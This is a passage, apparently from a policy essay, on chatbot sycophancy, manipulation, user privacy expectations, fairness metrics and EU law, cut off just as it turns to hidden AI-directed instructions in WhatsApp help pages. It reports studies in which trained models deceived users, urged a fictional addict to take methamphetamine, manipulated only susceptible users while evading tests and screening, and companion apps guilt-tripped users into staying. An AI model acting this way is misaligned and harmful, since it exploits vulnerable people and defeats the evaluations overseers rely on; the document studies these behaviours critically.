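DarkBench does not distinguish between users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied what happens when some users are easier for a chatbot to influence than others. They trained small open models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on approval from users simulated by language models. The conversations included therapy-style talks, travel bookings, advice on risky habits and political questions.

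The models learned to manipulate or deceive when doing so earned approval. A booking assistant, for instance, could learn to claim a booking had gone through when it had not. In the best-known example, a model told a fictional recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the working week.

The researchers then made most of the simulated users disapprove of such replies and only a few reward them. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify these users from what they said about themselves. The models manipulated them and behaved well with nearly everyone else. No one had programmed the models to do this, but varying their behaviour by user earned more approval than treating all users alike.

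Manipulation that targets only susceptible users is hard to find. If a chatbot manipulates the 2% of users who are susceptible and nobody else, a random sample of 1,000 conversations contains about 20 bad ones, and a tester who writes as an ordinary user sees none. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often failed to flag the trained models. Adding safety examples to the training, or having another model screen out bad conversations, helped in some settings, but in others the models learned subtler manipulation that the screening missed.

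The study used simulated users, so it doesn't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for manipulating them, or whether any company's product has learned to do it. The researchers also trained directly on user approval, whereas companies mix it with other signals, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. *When Chatbots Accommodate* offers a little evidence from real systems that replies vary with attachment. When users with a strong bond to their AI companion sought help, they got more warmth and less advice. But Replika, a companion app, gave strongly attached users more advice when their distress had an outside cause. Neither pattern proves manipulation, since a company could defend warmth towards a lonely person as good design. Judging that defence would require knowing how the replies affect users.

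## What surveys and experiments with people find

People's actual expectations are evidence of what they could reasonably expect, though no poll can settle that legal question. In several surveys from 2025 and 2026, researchers asked people about the storage and reuse of chatbot conversations. The answers vary considerably depending on whether the questions were about what people know or what they want.

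### Knowing about training and wanting it

By October 2025, six leading US companies were training their models on users' conversations, and some gave consumers no way to opt out, according to *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), an article from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI.

Many chatbot users in the UK seem to know that companies may train models on their chats, and not to mind much. In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a month. (One author works at Google and the rest at University College London.) About 76% had already considered that a company might train on their chats, and 74% were only slightly concerned or not concerned at all. Only 29% knew they could opt out, and 7% had done so.

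DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults in June 2026 suggests lower awareness than Malki and colleagues found. More than half (53%) did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default, and 58% were uncomfortable with the practice. DuckDuckGo ran the survey itself and offers a private chatbot, so it had an interest in the result. The survey also included people who never use chatbots. Malki and colleagues asked whether people had thought of the possibility, which is easier to say yes to than a question about whether they knew it for a fact.

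Users who know about training can still misunderstand their choices. In the British survey, 36% believed that opting out would also remove what the model had already learned from their data, and 43% expected that deleting a chat would do this within days. Companies cannot yet reliably remove what a model has learned from a person's data. People who think they can undo a choice later have less reason to worry about it now, so this misunderstanding may explain some of the calm that Malki and colleagues found.

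Only 9% of the respondents were quite or very concerned about training, but 59% were about one possible consequence, a company analysing budgeting chats and selling its predictions to credit agencies. Only a fifth had thought of that before. About the same share had considered that a chatbot might manipulate someone into giving away their bank details, and roughly half found this quite or very concerning once they read about it.

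In 2025 noyb, a privacy group that brings cases against technology companies, paid the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 German users of Meta's services about AI training on their personal data. noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025) gives the main result in its title. It also reports that 27% had not heard of Meta's plans, and argues that these people had no reasonable expectation of them. A lawyer for Meta could reply that, if "expect" means "predict", the 73% who had heard of the plans could expect the training. The 7% figure helps noyb only if expectations are about what people are entitled to, and even then what people want is different from what they are entitled to. The survey was also about social media data, which people usually post for others to see, whereas a chat feels private.

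### What people accept, and from whom

For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Tran, Lu and colleagues from the University of Washington and Rutgers surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users to find out what makes a use of chatbot conversations acceptable. Of these users, 82% considered such conversations sensitive, but nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT and over a third had discussed their finances.

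Each person then read 30 short scenarios in which a user's ChatGPT conversations were shared, and rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate this was. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including who received the chats, for what purpose and whether the user had agreed. Leaving users uninformed lowered the rating by about 4 points compared with asking for consent in advance. Informing users without asking for consent received about the same rating as asking. There was no detectable difference between recipients, such as a hospital and an insurance company, or between purposes, such as studying the risks of AI and advertising.

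Tran and colleagues conclude that users care most about procedural safeguards. Their figures could also mean that safeguards help a little but most people dislike the sharing itself. Even when the user has consented and the chats are anonymous, with all identifying details removed, the estimated rating for sharing them with a hospital to improve people's experience of AI is only 41, on the disapproving side of 50. The scenarios named the purpose of the sharing but didn't say what would happen to the user. The British respondents, who read about a damaged credit score, clearly did care what their data was for.

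The same Americans were much more willing to let a chatbot use their chat history to personalise its own answers. On average they rated their willingness at 63 out of 100, compared with 35 for their search history and 17 for their email. So a memory feature matches what many users accept. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of 20 people who used ChatGPT to develop software, 15 knew that information could carry over between conversations. They liked this when it helped with a continuing project and disliked it when irrelevant personal details kept coming up. The sample is very small, but the distinction fits the case of the man who confided in his chatbot about his sister. He could welcome a chatbot that remembers his job and still object to one that brings up his family when he asks about an investment.

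One in ten US adults uses chatbots for emotional support, according to *Americans and AI* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people by the non-profit Pew Research Center. In DuckDuckGo's sample, 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from a friend, parent, doctor or other trusted person. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the policies and interfaces of five major chatbots and found that the interfaces encourage intimacy while the policies give companies broad rights over what users type. If that is right, companies are encouraging users to expect privacy that their terms don't provide.

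### What people call fair in automated decisions

Researchers have also asked what people consider fair when a computer makes a decision about someone. Early studies started from the existing statistical criteria and looked for the one closest to ordinary people's judgements. Megha Srivastava and co-authors did this in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019) with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Demographic parity matched the workers' judgements best, but when the stakes were high, as in predicting crime, the workers considered accuracy more important than equality.

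Later studies cast doubt on whether people have one fairness criterion in mind. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants could choose from eight criteria or write their own. They chose counterfactual fairness 31 times, their own definitions 28 times and equality of opportunity 20 times. Twenty participants used different criteria for different characteristics. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) reports that most participants in a study of a job-matching system had no specific preference among the fairness metrics.

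People also seem to take base rates into account. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), 85 people judged models that performed equally or unequally well for two groups. They favoured equal accuracy when they had no information about the groups or believed they were alike. When they learned of real differences between the groups, they often judged forced equality to be the unfair option. The fairness criteria conflict mathematically only when base rates differ, so lay opinion is least settled in the cases where a bank would need guidance.

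In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) gave 777 Americans one of four scenarios and asked how acceptable it would be for an employee, or an automated system, to make the decision. Participants then had to choose between goals that are hard to achieve together, such as less bias and more accuracy, and explain their choice.

| Scenario | Found a human decision acceptable | Found an automated decision acceptable | Chose accuracy over less bias |
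|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance premium | 49% | 48% | 78% |
| Hiring | 76% | 44% | 68% |
| Prison sentence | 46% | 33% | 80% |
| Mortgage interest rate | 73% | 46% | 75% |

The wording of the questions explains much of the apparent indifference to bias in the last column. In the hiring version, the bias was a preference for brunettes, and the only system without it gave applicants a "highly incorrect" chance of being hired. Few people would give up a working system to remove a bias about hair color. They might answer differently if the bias concerned race, or if removing it reduced accuracy only slightly.

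In their written explanations, participants called a wrong result unfair whichever group it affected, for instance when a low-risk client pays too much. They thought that leaks of personal information could lead to discrimination. They also considered weak security unfair, because employees could tamper with the system to penalise a group or raise customers' premiums. One participant preferred human decisions for prisoners because "People can change, and patterns can be broken", which is an objection to judging a person by statistics at all.

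This idea of fairness is much wider than any of the statistical criteria, and it overlaps with recital 71 of the GDPR, which also mentions security. However, Bosri and colleagues had just made participants weigh fairness against accuracy, privacy and security, which may be why their answers connected them. People asked only what fairness means might not have mentioned security.

All of this research is about decisions such as loans and criminal sentences, so it provides little evidence about advice, where the user may not realise that there is anything to judge.

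### Cheng and colleagues on taking the user's side

The fullest evidence on advice comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in the journal *Science*. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several open models, endorse what a user has done or plans to do. They used three sets of prompts:

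- On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' rate was on average 48% higher.
- The researchers took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every one, the forum had decided that they were. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.
- On 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

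The paper's headline result is that models endorsed users 49% more often than humans did. This number seems to be the average of the three figures in percentage points. It cannot be a relative increase for all three, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero by design.

The rates also leave out the many replies that took no explicit side. For a typical model, only about 1,430 of the 6,560 replies about harmful acts explicitly endorsed or rejected the act, so explicit endorsements made up roughly a tenth of all replies. That is less alarming than 47%, although Cheng and colleagues found that people often read a neutral reply as approval. Companies' own tests of sycophancy suggest that newer models may do better.

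The three experiments that followed, with 2,405 Americans in total, are harder to dismiss. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot instructed either to take the participant's side, about as often as commercial models do, or not to. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

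| Effect of the sycophantic version | Imagined dispute, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source also varied (801 people) | Real dispute, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.53 points (43%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 points (28%) | −1.03 points (21%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects are smallest in the most realistic setting, but half a point is still notable after one short conversation. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had received the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the flattering one. One likely reason is that the flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

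A warm, human tone made no significant difference to these effects, and neither did telling participants that the reply came from a person instead of an AI. Participants trusted the reply more when told a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much when they were told it came from an AI. A notice saying "you are talking to an AI" would therefore probably not have protected them.

Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic model. They rated its replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in the two experiments for which the paper gives percentages, they were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They also had more trust in its competence and honesty. Many described it as "objective" or "fair".

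The study compared endorsement with disapproval but had no group that received a neutral reply or no reply. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people humbler rather than the sycophantic one making them surer. In the live chats, nobody could establish who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel less like apologising. The ratings record only what people intended just after the chat, and no one checked whether they later reconciled.

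Haya Coll, a language technology researcher in Madrid who commented on the findings, thinks the danger is greatest for psychologically vulnerable people. Cheng and colleagues found similar effects across ages, personalities and levels of experience with AI. Both can be true, because a general sample contains few people in a crisis.

### Persuasion, with and without personal data

A sycophantic chatbot strengthens a view that the user already holds, but other experiments have tested whether a chatbot can change people's views and whether having personal information about them helps. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate a topic online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received a few facts about the participant, such as age, education and politics. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant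 would agree more with the opponent after the debate were 81% higher than with a human who lacked them. The margin of error is wide, from 26% to 161%. Without the facts, GPT-4 did not clearly beat the human debaters.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found much less benefit from personal data. Their study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, covered almost 77,000 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Personalising the arguments added less than one percentage point to the change in people's views. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and instructing it to use a better strategy increased it by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

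The larger study deserves more weight on politics, where presenting many facts may persuade nearly everyone. Personal data could help persuade people more when the subject is personal. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on marketing, health and political messages, in which messages written by ChatGPT were more influential when they matched the reader's personality or politics.

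In a Google DeepMind trial, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days asking a chatbot for relationship advice. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that remembered their earlier sessions, one that had a profile of them from a questionnaire, or one that had no information about them. How close people felt to the chatbot and how competent they thought it was changed mainly with repeated use, whether or not it was personalised. Personalisation did affect how they sought advice and what they disclosed.

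This result offers some reassurance about memory, but less than it seems to. In a two-day pilot, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, so Akbulut and colleagues instructed it not to do so in the main trial. A company that omitted that instruction might get a different result. The trial also lasted only five days, while the man in the example confided in his chatbot for weeks.

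Changing someone's mind is not in itself harmful. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 argue with 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories, using evidence against each person's theory. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. An experiment that measures only how much beliefs change cannot distinguish persuasion through evidence from manipulation.

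### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Emotional appeals are a clearer case, because they give the user no reason to change their mind. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. Across 1,200 farewells on six popular apps, about four in ten replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some were worded as if the user were not free to go.

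The researchers then tested these tactics in controlled chats with 3,300 US adults. The most effective tactic increased activity in the app after the goodbye by up to 14 times, compared with an ordinary farewell. The increase is probably so large because people who get an ordinary farewell usually just leave. People stayed because they were curious or annoyed, not because they were enjoying themselves. When asked, they often recognised the manipulation and said it made them more likely to give up the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive.

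### When people like what harms them

A company that counted only messages would consider the guilt-inducing farewell a success, but a survey of users would reveal the problem. Sycophancy is harder to detect this way because users say they like it. A company that had run the live-chat experiment as a product test, measuring quality, trust and willingness to return, would have released the sycophantic version, much as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update.

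The participants could not have reported the harm, because each used only one version of the chatbot and could not know how they would have felt after using the other. Detecting it required assigning participants to versions at random and asking them about the dispute instead of the chatbot.

Surveys of what people expect can also miss the harm, because someone who has used an agreeable chatbot for a year will probably come to expect agreement. No experiment has yet followed people long enough to show this shift.

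Better survey questions would help. The British users hardly minded training when it was described in the abstract, but they minded a good deal once a scenario described the consequences. Researchers could ask people, before they use the product, whether they would want an adviser that left them surer of themselves and less willing to apologise. They could also ask the other people in the dispute, such as the sister, who are not included in satisfaction surveys.

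Some users might still say yes. A person who has had a terrible day may want comfort, and it would be patronising to call that a harm. But participants who praised the sycophantic chatbot for being objective liked it partly because they mistakenly thought they were getting an outside opinion.

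## Which conception captures sycophancy and manipulation

In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed a dispute with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. Whether this is unfair depends on the conception of fairness and on whether the chatbot flatters everyone equally, flatters some groups more than others, or uses what it remembers or infers about a user's weaknesses to steer them.

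### A chatbot that flatters everyone equally

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B each describe a bad plan to a chatbot. The chatbot endorses 60% of the plans in each group, while human advisers would endorse 40%. The company then changes the chatbot's training, and the endorsement rates fall to 40% in group A and 50% in group B.

| Invented figures | Before the fix | After the fix |
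|---|---|---|
| Plans endorsed in group a | 600 | 400 |
| Plans endorsed in group b | 600 | 500 |
| Plans human advisers would endorse, both groups | 800 | 800 |
| Excess endorsements | 400 | 100 |
| Gap between the groups | 0 points | 10 points |

An auditor who compared only the groups would prefer the chatbot before the fix. But both groups are better off after it, because the chatbot tells 200 fewer people in group a and 100 fewer in group b that their bad plan is good. The company could close the gap by raising group a's rate to 50%, but this would double the excess to 200 and help nobody. People in group b do have a complaint, because all the remaining excess falls on them, and the sensible remedy is to lower their rate too.

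An even more awkward case for statistical fairness is a chatbot that praises every plan, good or bad. It satisfies demographic parity and equalised odds exactly, because the rate of praise is 100% in every group, for good and bad plans alike. It also satisfies individual and counterfactual fairness, since it treats everyone the same. It fails predictive parity only if one group has a larger share of good plans.

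Researchers can still measure sycophancy statistically without comparing groups. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measures whether a chatbot gives more considerations for the user's initial leaning than against it. The paper also rates flattery on a scale from 1 to 9, and the average across 30 tasks was above the neutral midpoint.

Counting an excess requires a benchmark, though, and statistics cannot supply one. The example's benchmark is human advisers, who endorse 40% of the bad plans. Someone who thinks no adviser should endorse a bad plan would instead count 1,200 wrongful endorsements before the fix and 900 after it.

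Under the EDPB's definition, processing is unfair if it is unjustifiably detrimental or misleading to the data subject, even if everyone else is treated the same way, so showing unfairness doesn't require a comparison between groups. It is still hard to prove in an individual case. Before the fix, 1,200 people received an endorsement, and human advisers would have given about 800 of them the same answer. Nobody can tell who the other 400 or so are, so a person who complains alone has roughly a one in three chance of being among them. A regulator that examines the whole system can rely on the total, but only if someone has measured it.

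*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that users want flattery, which the company might offer as a justification. A team at Meta examined three datasets in which people had chosen between chatbot replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. The results also depended on who was asked. When a user made an invalid moral claim, visitors to a public chatbot-ranking site favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while annotators from five countries, in a project on diverse values, slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

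### Sycophancy as a counterfactual condition

The statistical approach does much better if it compares opinions instead of groups. A researcher can keep the request fixed, change only what the user thinks of the plan, and require the same answer:

P(Ŷ = 1 | X = x, U = for) = P(Ŷ = 1 | X = x, U = against)

Here Ŷ is 1 if the chatbot endorses the plan, X is everything relevant about the plan, and U is the user's stated opinion. The condition has the same form as counterfactual fairness, with opinion in place of sex or race. It is easier to test because a researcher only has to change a sentence in the prompt.

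A chatbot that sides with whoever is typing fails this condition, even if it does so equally for everyone. The condition therefore detects the sycophancy that group comparisons miss. (It would not detect a chatbot that praises every plan even when the user has doubts, but that chatbot is uncritical rather than sycophantic.)

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, turn the idea into a score. They add a remark such as "I think maybe" or "I'm certain" to a question, pointing towards one answer or away from it, and calculate

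S = log₁₀ [(P(answer | nudge towards it) + τ) / (P(answer | nudge away from it) + τ)]

The constant τ, one millionth, only prevents division by zero. A score of zero means the nudge made no difference, and a negative score means the model tended to contradict the user. The remark contains no new facts, so Bhalla and Gligorić attribute any change to social pressure.

The study tested six models on Reddit disputes, comparisons of two answers, and debate questions. On the disputes, Mistral Large 3 had an average score of 0.52, meaning it gave a verdict about 3.3 times as often when the user leaned towards that verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13, or about 1.3 times as often. Scores generally rose when the user sounded more certain.

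The highest scores are less informative. Mistral reached 5.97 in one condition, close to the maximum of about 6 set by τ. A score that high means the model never gave the answer when nudged away from it. One exception among the 500 prompts would have brought the score below 3.

The condition also suggests a fix, which is to have models consider what they would answer if the user had assumed the opposite. When Bhalla and Gligorić tried this on debate questions with a very certain user, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02. Telling models not to be sycophantic worked less well and made some of them worse. None of the EDPB's fourteen elements gives engineers instructions this precise.

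### When the answer should depend on the user

Still, a good adviser sometimes changes an answer because of what the user thinks. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) measures how often a model agrees with each side of a question. When playing a casual friend, the model agreed with either side on cats and dogs at least 95% of the time. The test counts this as sycophancy, but it would do little harm to a dog owner. On remote work, the model agreed with one side 100% of the time and the other 10%. That is not sycophantic, though someone on the side it rarely agreed with might call it biased.

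An opinion can also be evidence, as Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, point out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot estimates a 30% chance that the friend's business will survive. The man with the savings then says he is sure it will. If people say this about 80% of the businesses that survive and 40% of those that fail, Bayes' rule gives a new estimate of

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.46

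A chatbot that moves to 46% has learned something from him, while one that moves to 70% has given his opinion too much weight. Both would violate the strict counterfactual condition.

Atwell and colleagues therefore add a control in which an unnamed third party holds the same opinion. If the answer shifts more when the opinion is the user's than when it is the third party's, they treat the difference as sycophancy. They found such differences in predictions about conversations and judgements about morality and cultural norms. The control is a clear improvement, but it assumes that the two opinions are equally good evidence. The man knows his friend, but an unnamed third party may not know him, so some of the extra shift could be reasonable.

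*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) proposes another check, varying whether the user can see the answer. If approval-seeking drives a model's agreement, the model should agree less when the user cannot see its answer. On factual questions, researchers can also count corrections separately from right answers that become wrong, as *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) does.

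Some statements, such as a user's plan to resign, can't be checked against an answer key. For these cases, Bhattacharjee and colleagues have a grading model first classify the user's claim, for example as valid, refuted, contested or a matter of personal experience. The grader then marks a reply as sycophantic only if it failed to challenge a claim that needed challenging. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 examples.

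The test has now changed from whether the answer varies with the user's opinion to whether it varies without good reason. Deciding what counts as a good reason means judging what an adviser owes the person asking, and applying "unjustifiably" in the EDPB's definition requires a similar judgement.

### A chatbot that flatters some groups more

Suppose a chatbot endorses the bad plans of 40% of men and 50% of women. A woman who is told that her plan is brave cannot tell from her own conversation, which looks normal, that a man with the same plan might have received a warning. The overall rate of 45% is also not far above that of human advisers. Finding the difference requires comparing many conversations with men and women.

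Statistical fairness is indispensable here because a regulator cannot enforce data protection law's prohibition on unlawful discrimination without figures for different groups. The audit that compared GPT-4.1's agreement with women and with men produced such figures, though some of its groups were small.

In lending, approval usually benefits the applicant, but endorsing a plan helps someone if the plan is good and harms them if it is bad. A higher overall endorsement rate could therefore reflect either encouragement or bad advice. Equalised odds distinguishes the two by comparing endorsement rates separately for good and bad plans.

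There is little evidence on how common this kind of unequal flattery is. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots with memory, found that turning memory on made replies more deferential to users with very different backgrounds and interests. That suggests memory may increase flattery for everyone, but the finding comes from comparing word clouds, and the test was not designed to compare protected groups.

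The people most at risk may not belong to a protected group. Equality law does not generally protect people because they are lonely or in debt, whereas fairness in data protection law can take any vulnerability into account. A researcher could compare lonely users with others, but would first have to find out who is lonely. A company that infers this from its users' messages creates the information that a manipulative chatbot would need.

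### A chatbot that uses what people confide

The man in the running example had told his chatbot that he wished somebody believed in him. Some evidence suggests that such information makes chatbots more agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links memory profiles to more agreement, but reports no such increase in Llama 4 Scout.

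Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that a personal conversation raised inappropriate agreement even when it came from a different person, while long analytical texts slightly reduced such agreement. A company could use the first finding to argue that the man's own secrets did not cause the flattery, because anyone's would have had a similar effect. But the company gave the model his conversation and could have left it out.

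A chatbot can agree with users more without manipulating them. The experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, which used simulated users, is still the clearest evidence that a chatbot can learn to target vulnerable people.

A statistical test of this case would compare the chatbot's replies with the memory on and off. A difference would show that the stored remarks affected the replies, but not whether the chatbot used them for the man or against him. If it remembers that he lost money on an earlier venture, it should be more cautious. If it remembers that he wants someone to believe in him, it could use that to comfort him or to push him into paying by Friday. Each of these uses would show up in the test as a changed reply.

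Legal fairness is better suited to this distinction, because it covers exploitation and what people could reasonably expect when they confided in the chatbot. Häuselmann proposes non-manipulation as a separate component of fairness, which the later article with Custers does not list. This component concerns whether the processing "creates risks" of manipulation, so a regulator would not have to prove that the man was manipulated. Häuselmann also notes that revealing emotions can make a person more vulnerable.

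### Does data protection law reach a chatbot's replies?

Legal fairness applies only to personal data. With an ordinary chatbot account, the company processes the man's personal data when it receives his message, links it to his account and runs it through a model to produce an answer about his life. The company might object that a flattering reply is just text, but this objection is weak because the processing happens whatever the reply says.

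The reply is probably personal data too. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data, because information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. A reply that assesses someone's plan to resign is similar to an examiner's comment.

Legal fairness would not apply if the man ran an open model on his own laptop, because no company would process his messages and his own use would be exempt as a household activity. The model might still flatter him in the same words and could do the same harm.

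It can also be hard to hold the right company responsible. Suppose a budgeting app offers a chatbot that runs on another company's model. The app's owner decides why and how to process users' messages, so it is normally the controller. The model company may be only a processor, even though its training made the model sycophantic. The duty of fairness then falls mainly on the app's owner, which cannot retrain the model but can test it, limit its memory or choose another supplier. The model company is the controller for the personal data it used in training, but the people in that data are mostly not the people who get the chatbot's bad advice.

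The GDPR protects third parties unevenly. The man's sister is a data subject, but if he has a wife whom he never mentions, she might lose her share of the savings and still have no claim to fair processing. Article 35 requires an impact assessment when processing is likely to create a high risk for "natural persons", which could include her, but the assessment has to cover only the risks to data subjects.

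Harm to society is even harder to capture. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, worry that chatbots will make people's opinions more alike and weaken their critical thinking, even if no single reply does much damage. They argue that the GDPR misses such effects because it protects individuals. Article 22, for instance, restricts automated decisions only where they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

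The legal argument is right, though some of the evidence for the harm is thin, such as a brain study of 54 people. Comparing groups would not reveal a harm that affects everyone equally, so researchers would have to track the whole population over time.

### Is fairness too vague for replies that are not false?

Li and colleagues also raise an objection that applies to all three chatbots. The GDPR's accuracy principle depends on someone being able to find an error and correct it. "Your plan is brave" contains no error, so the right to have inaccurate data corrected doesn't help against it. They call such outputs "non-false but harmful". They dismiss fairness as an alternative in half a sentence, calling it "too ambiguous for effective regulation".

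They are right about accuracy, and this makes fairness more important, because few other principles in the GDPR could cover a harmful compliment. They dismiss fairness too quickly, since they give no example of a regulator trying and failing to apply it to such a reply. Häuselmann also considers the vagueness a serious problem but thinks courts and the EDPB can solve it through interpretation, without new legislation.

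Häuselmann's components reduce the vagueness without removing it. Almost any persuasive text creates some risk of manipulation, and the component sets no limit on how much is acceptable. A limit is hardly needed to judge a chatbot that uses a man's loneliness to hurry him into a payment, but mild flattery is difficult to judge without one. If human advisers endorse 40% of bad plans, a chatbot that endorses 60% may be unfair, but nobody could tell from the word "fairly" whether 45% is acceptable.

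Statistics could make the legal duty more definite. A regulator might require companies to show that their chatbots endorse bad plans no more often than competent human advisers do, within a stated margin. Someone would still have to choose the plans, the advisers and the margin, and people would disagree about all three, but companies would at least know what to test before release.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

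Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, to distort people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The delays the EU adopted in July 2026 concern high-risk systems, not this ban.

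Li and colleagues consider the ban too narrow because they read it as covering only manipulation that is both intentional and subliminal. The text is somewhat broader. Deceptive techniques need not be subliminal, and distorting behaviour can be the system's effect rather than its objective. According to a recital, the company also need not have intended the harm. However, the ban still contains the word "purposefully", and a company whose chatbot became sycophantic as a side effect of training would rely on that word.

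The ban would therefore probably not cover a chatbot that flatters everyone mildly, or one that flatters women a little more than men. It is more likely to cover the chatbot that exploits the man's loneliness. Losing his life savings could count as significant harm, because the European Commission's guidelines include harm to financial interests. Purpose would be easier to show if the company had found the behaviour in its tests and kept it because it increased use.

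Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness is not listed, and it is doubtful whether it counts as a social situation. In *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, Boine (2025) argues that the EU's ban is too narrow because the law is based on a mistaken view of human rationality and free will, and describes the gaps this leaves for AI companions.

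The AI Act does have two advantages over data protection law. It applies even when no personal data is involved, and it covers harm to other people, so the wife's losses would be relevant.

### Consumer law on unfair practices

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require personal data either, and it sets no minimum level of harm. Häuselmann explains that it blacklists some practices, prohibits misleading and aggressive ones, and applies a general test to the rest. Under that test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and distorts, or is likely to distort, consumers' economic behaviour, so that they make a transactional decision they would not otherwise have made.

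The main restriction is that consumer law covers only transactional decisions, which are decisions about a product, such as whether to buy, pay for or keep it. The man's decision to renew his chatbot subscription qualifies. His decision to give his savings to a friend probably does not, because the chatbot company is not selling him a share in the friend's business. Consumer law therefore deals better with flattery that sells the chatbot than with flattery that leads the user into ruinous decisions about other things. It fits companion apps that make people feel guilty for leaving, and a company that advertises honest advice when its tests show that the advice is not honest.

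The directive's usual test is a practice's effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and observant. If a trader could foresee that the practice would affect only a clearly identifiable vulnerable group, the test is its effect on an average member of that group. The directive defines vulnerability by infirmity, age or credulity, so a healthy adult going through a miserable month may again fall outside the definition.

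The directive is still in force, and the Digital Fairness Act is only a proposal.

| | Legal fairness under the GDPR | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it require personal data? | Yes | No | No |
| What is the threshold? | An unjustified adverse effect, or processing that is unexpected or misleading | Significant harm, plus a subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | A likely effect on a decision about a product |
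| Whose harm counts? | Data subjects' | Anyone's | Consumers' |
| Would it cover equal flattery? | Possibly | Probably not | If it misleads people about the service or keeps them paying |
| Would it cover exploiting a confided weakness? | Yes, most clearly of the three | If purposeful and seriously harmful | If it affects a decision about the product |

### The hidden instructions in WhatsApp's help pages

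In October 2026, WIRED reported that WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, had left hidden instructions for an AI in its help pages. The finding came from Redact, which sells data deletion and so has an interest in the subject. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026), by Redact's founder, describes the finding in detail. Redact read 545 pages and found that 80 of them contained text that never appeared on screen, in 102 blocks, most of which were harmless.

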